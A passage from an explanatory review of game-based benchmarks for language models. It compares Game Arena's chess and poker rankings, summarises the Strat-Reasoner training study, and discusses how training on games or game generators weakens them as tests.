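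The hands come in episodes of 100. A model sees the full history of the episode, including the rival's cards from every finished hand, and is told to play a balanced strategy and depart from it only to exploit the rival's habits. Both players can therefore adapt. This comes closer than GENSTRAT to meeting the requirement for adaptive opponents, but only partly meets it, because the memory disappears after 100 hands and players don't train against each other between episodes the way the Go adversary trained against KataGo. The scores also combine skill at adapting with ordinary skill at poker.

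The rankings differ sharply between games. The table gives the nine models with published ratings in both chess and poker. The poker score is the number of big blinds, a fixed forced bet, that a model won per 100 hands:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
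| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.12. In Werewolf, the two Gemini models led again. GENSTRAT's much higher correlations do not necessarily contradict the low correlation here. GENSTRAT tests models ranging from the newest to Llama 3.3, and rankings agree more easily when ability varies widely. Its games also share an engine and give every player a list of legal moves, whereas Game Arena's chess players have to work out the legal moves themselves and lose if they fail four times in a row.

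The poker scores also depend on who takes part. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it finished third overall because it won a lot from GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

Familiar games remain a problem in head-to-head play. In ordinary chess, all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a version that starts from 20 popular openings, and the ranking stayed much the same. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on one memorised opening, but a model may know all 20 because they are popular.

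Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, found that the time allowed for a move can also change how models rank. In their two-player wargame, models that reason at length did best when players took turns, but faster models without long reasoning often beat them in real time.

Any model that reads text can enter Game Arena, and its rankings are repeatable for a given set of competitors because it runs many games. The opponents adapt for a while. Evidence so far suggests that its scores do not predict results elsewhere, since even its chess ranking does not predict its poker ranking.

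### When the test games become training games

Games that test language models can also train them. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. At each turn the model writes down what it thinks the other player intended, what the other player expects it to do, its own intention and its prediction of the other player's next move. The training program can read both players' reasoning. It compares these guesses with what the other player actually wrote and did, and scores the match from 0 to 1. A model gets credit for good guesses as well as for winning:

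advantage = (result compared with average) + ω × (quality of guesses compared with average)

The weight ω sets how much the guesses count. Without this signal, the model made little progress in Hanabi.

He and colleagues then tested the trained models on a larger relative of each game that they had not trained on. These are the average scores, for the player who moves first in the competitive games:

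| Game | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (trained) | 65.2 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| Connect Four (new) | 62.8 | 75.9 | 64.9 |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 70.7 | 94.0 | 92.4 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 61.4 | 70.1 | 83.5 |
| Small Hanabi (trained) | 58.5 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Larger Hanabi (new) | 55.5 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The average gain was 23.5 points on the trained games and 11.7 on the new ones, so about half of it carried over. This suggests that training on small games can teach skills that are useful in larger ones. The results also show that training on a game makes it a poor test. In Kuhn poker the trained model looks slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more general model. In Leduc poker, which is only a little more complicated, the trained model is 13 points worse, so testing with Kuhn poker alone would have ranked the two in the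 wrong order.

These scores do not by themselves measure strategic ability. The opponents in the competitive games are fixed programs, and in poker they play an equilibrium strategy, which does not try to exploit the model's habits. He and colleagues also trained their models for a particular game and order of play, which favours them in the comparison with general models.

A generator protects a test from this only if developers don't also train on the generator. *GameSmith* (2026) already uses synthesised games to scale up training by self-play. A model that has practised on thousands of generated betting games has learned what such games have in common, even if it has never seen the next one. A good score on new games from the same generator would therefore no longer show how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of game. Testers can respond by holding back whole families of rules, as Shadarevian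 and colleagues in effect did when they added a market and a negotiation to a benchmark of betting games.
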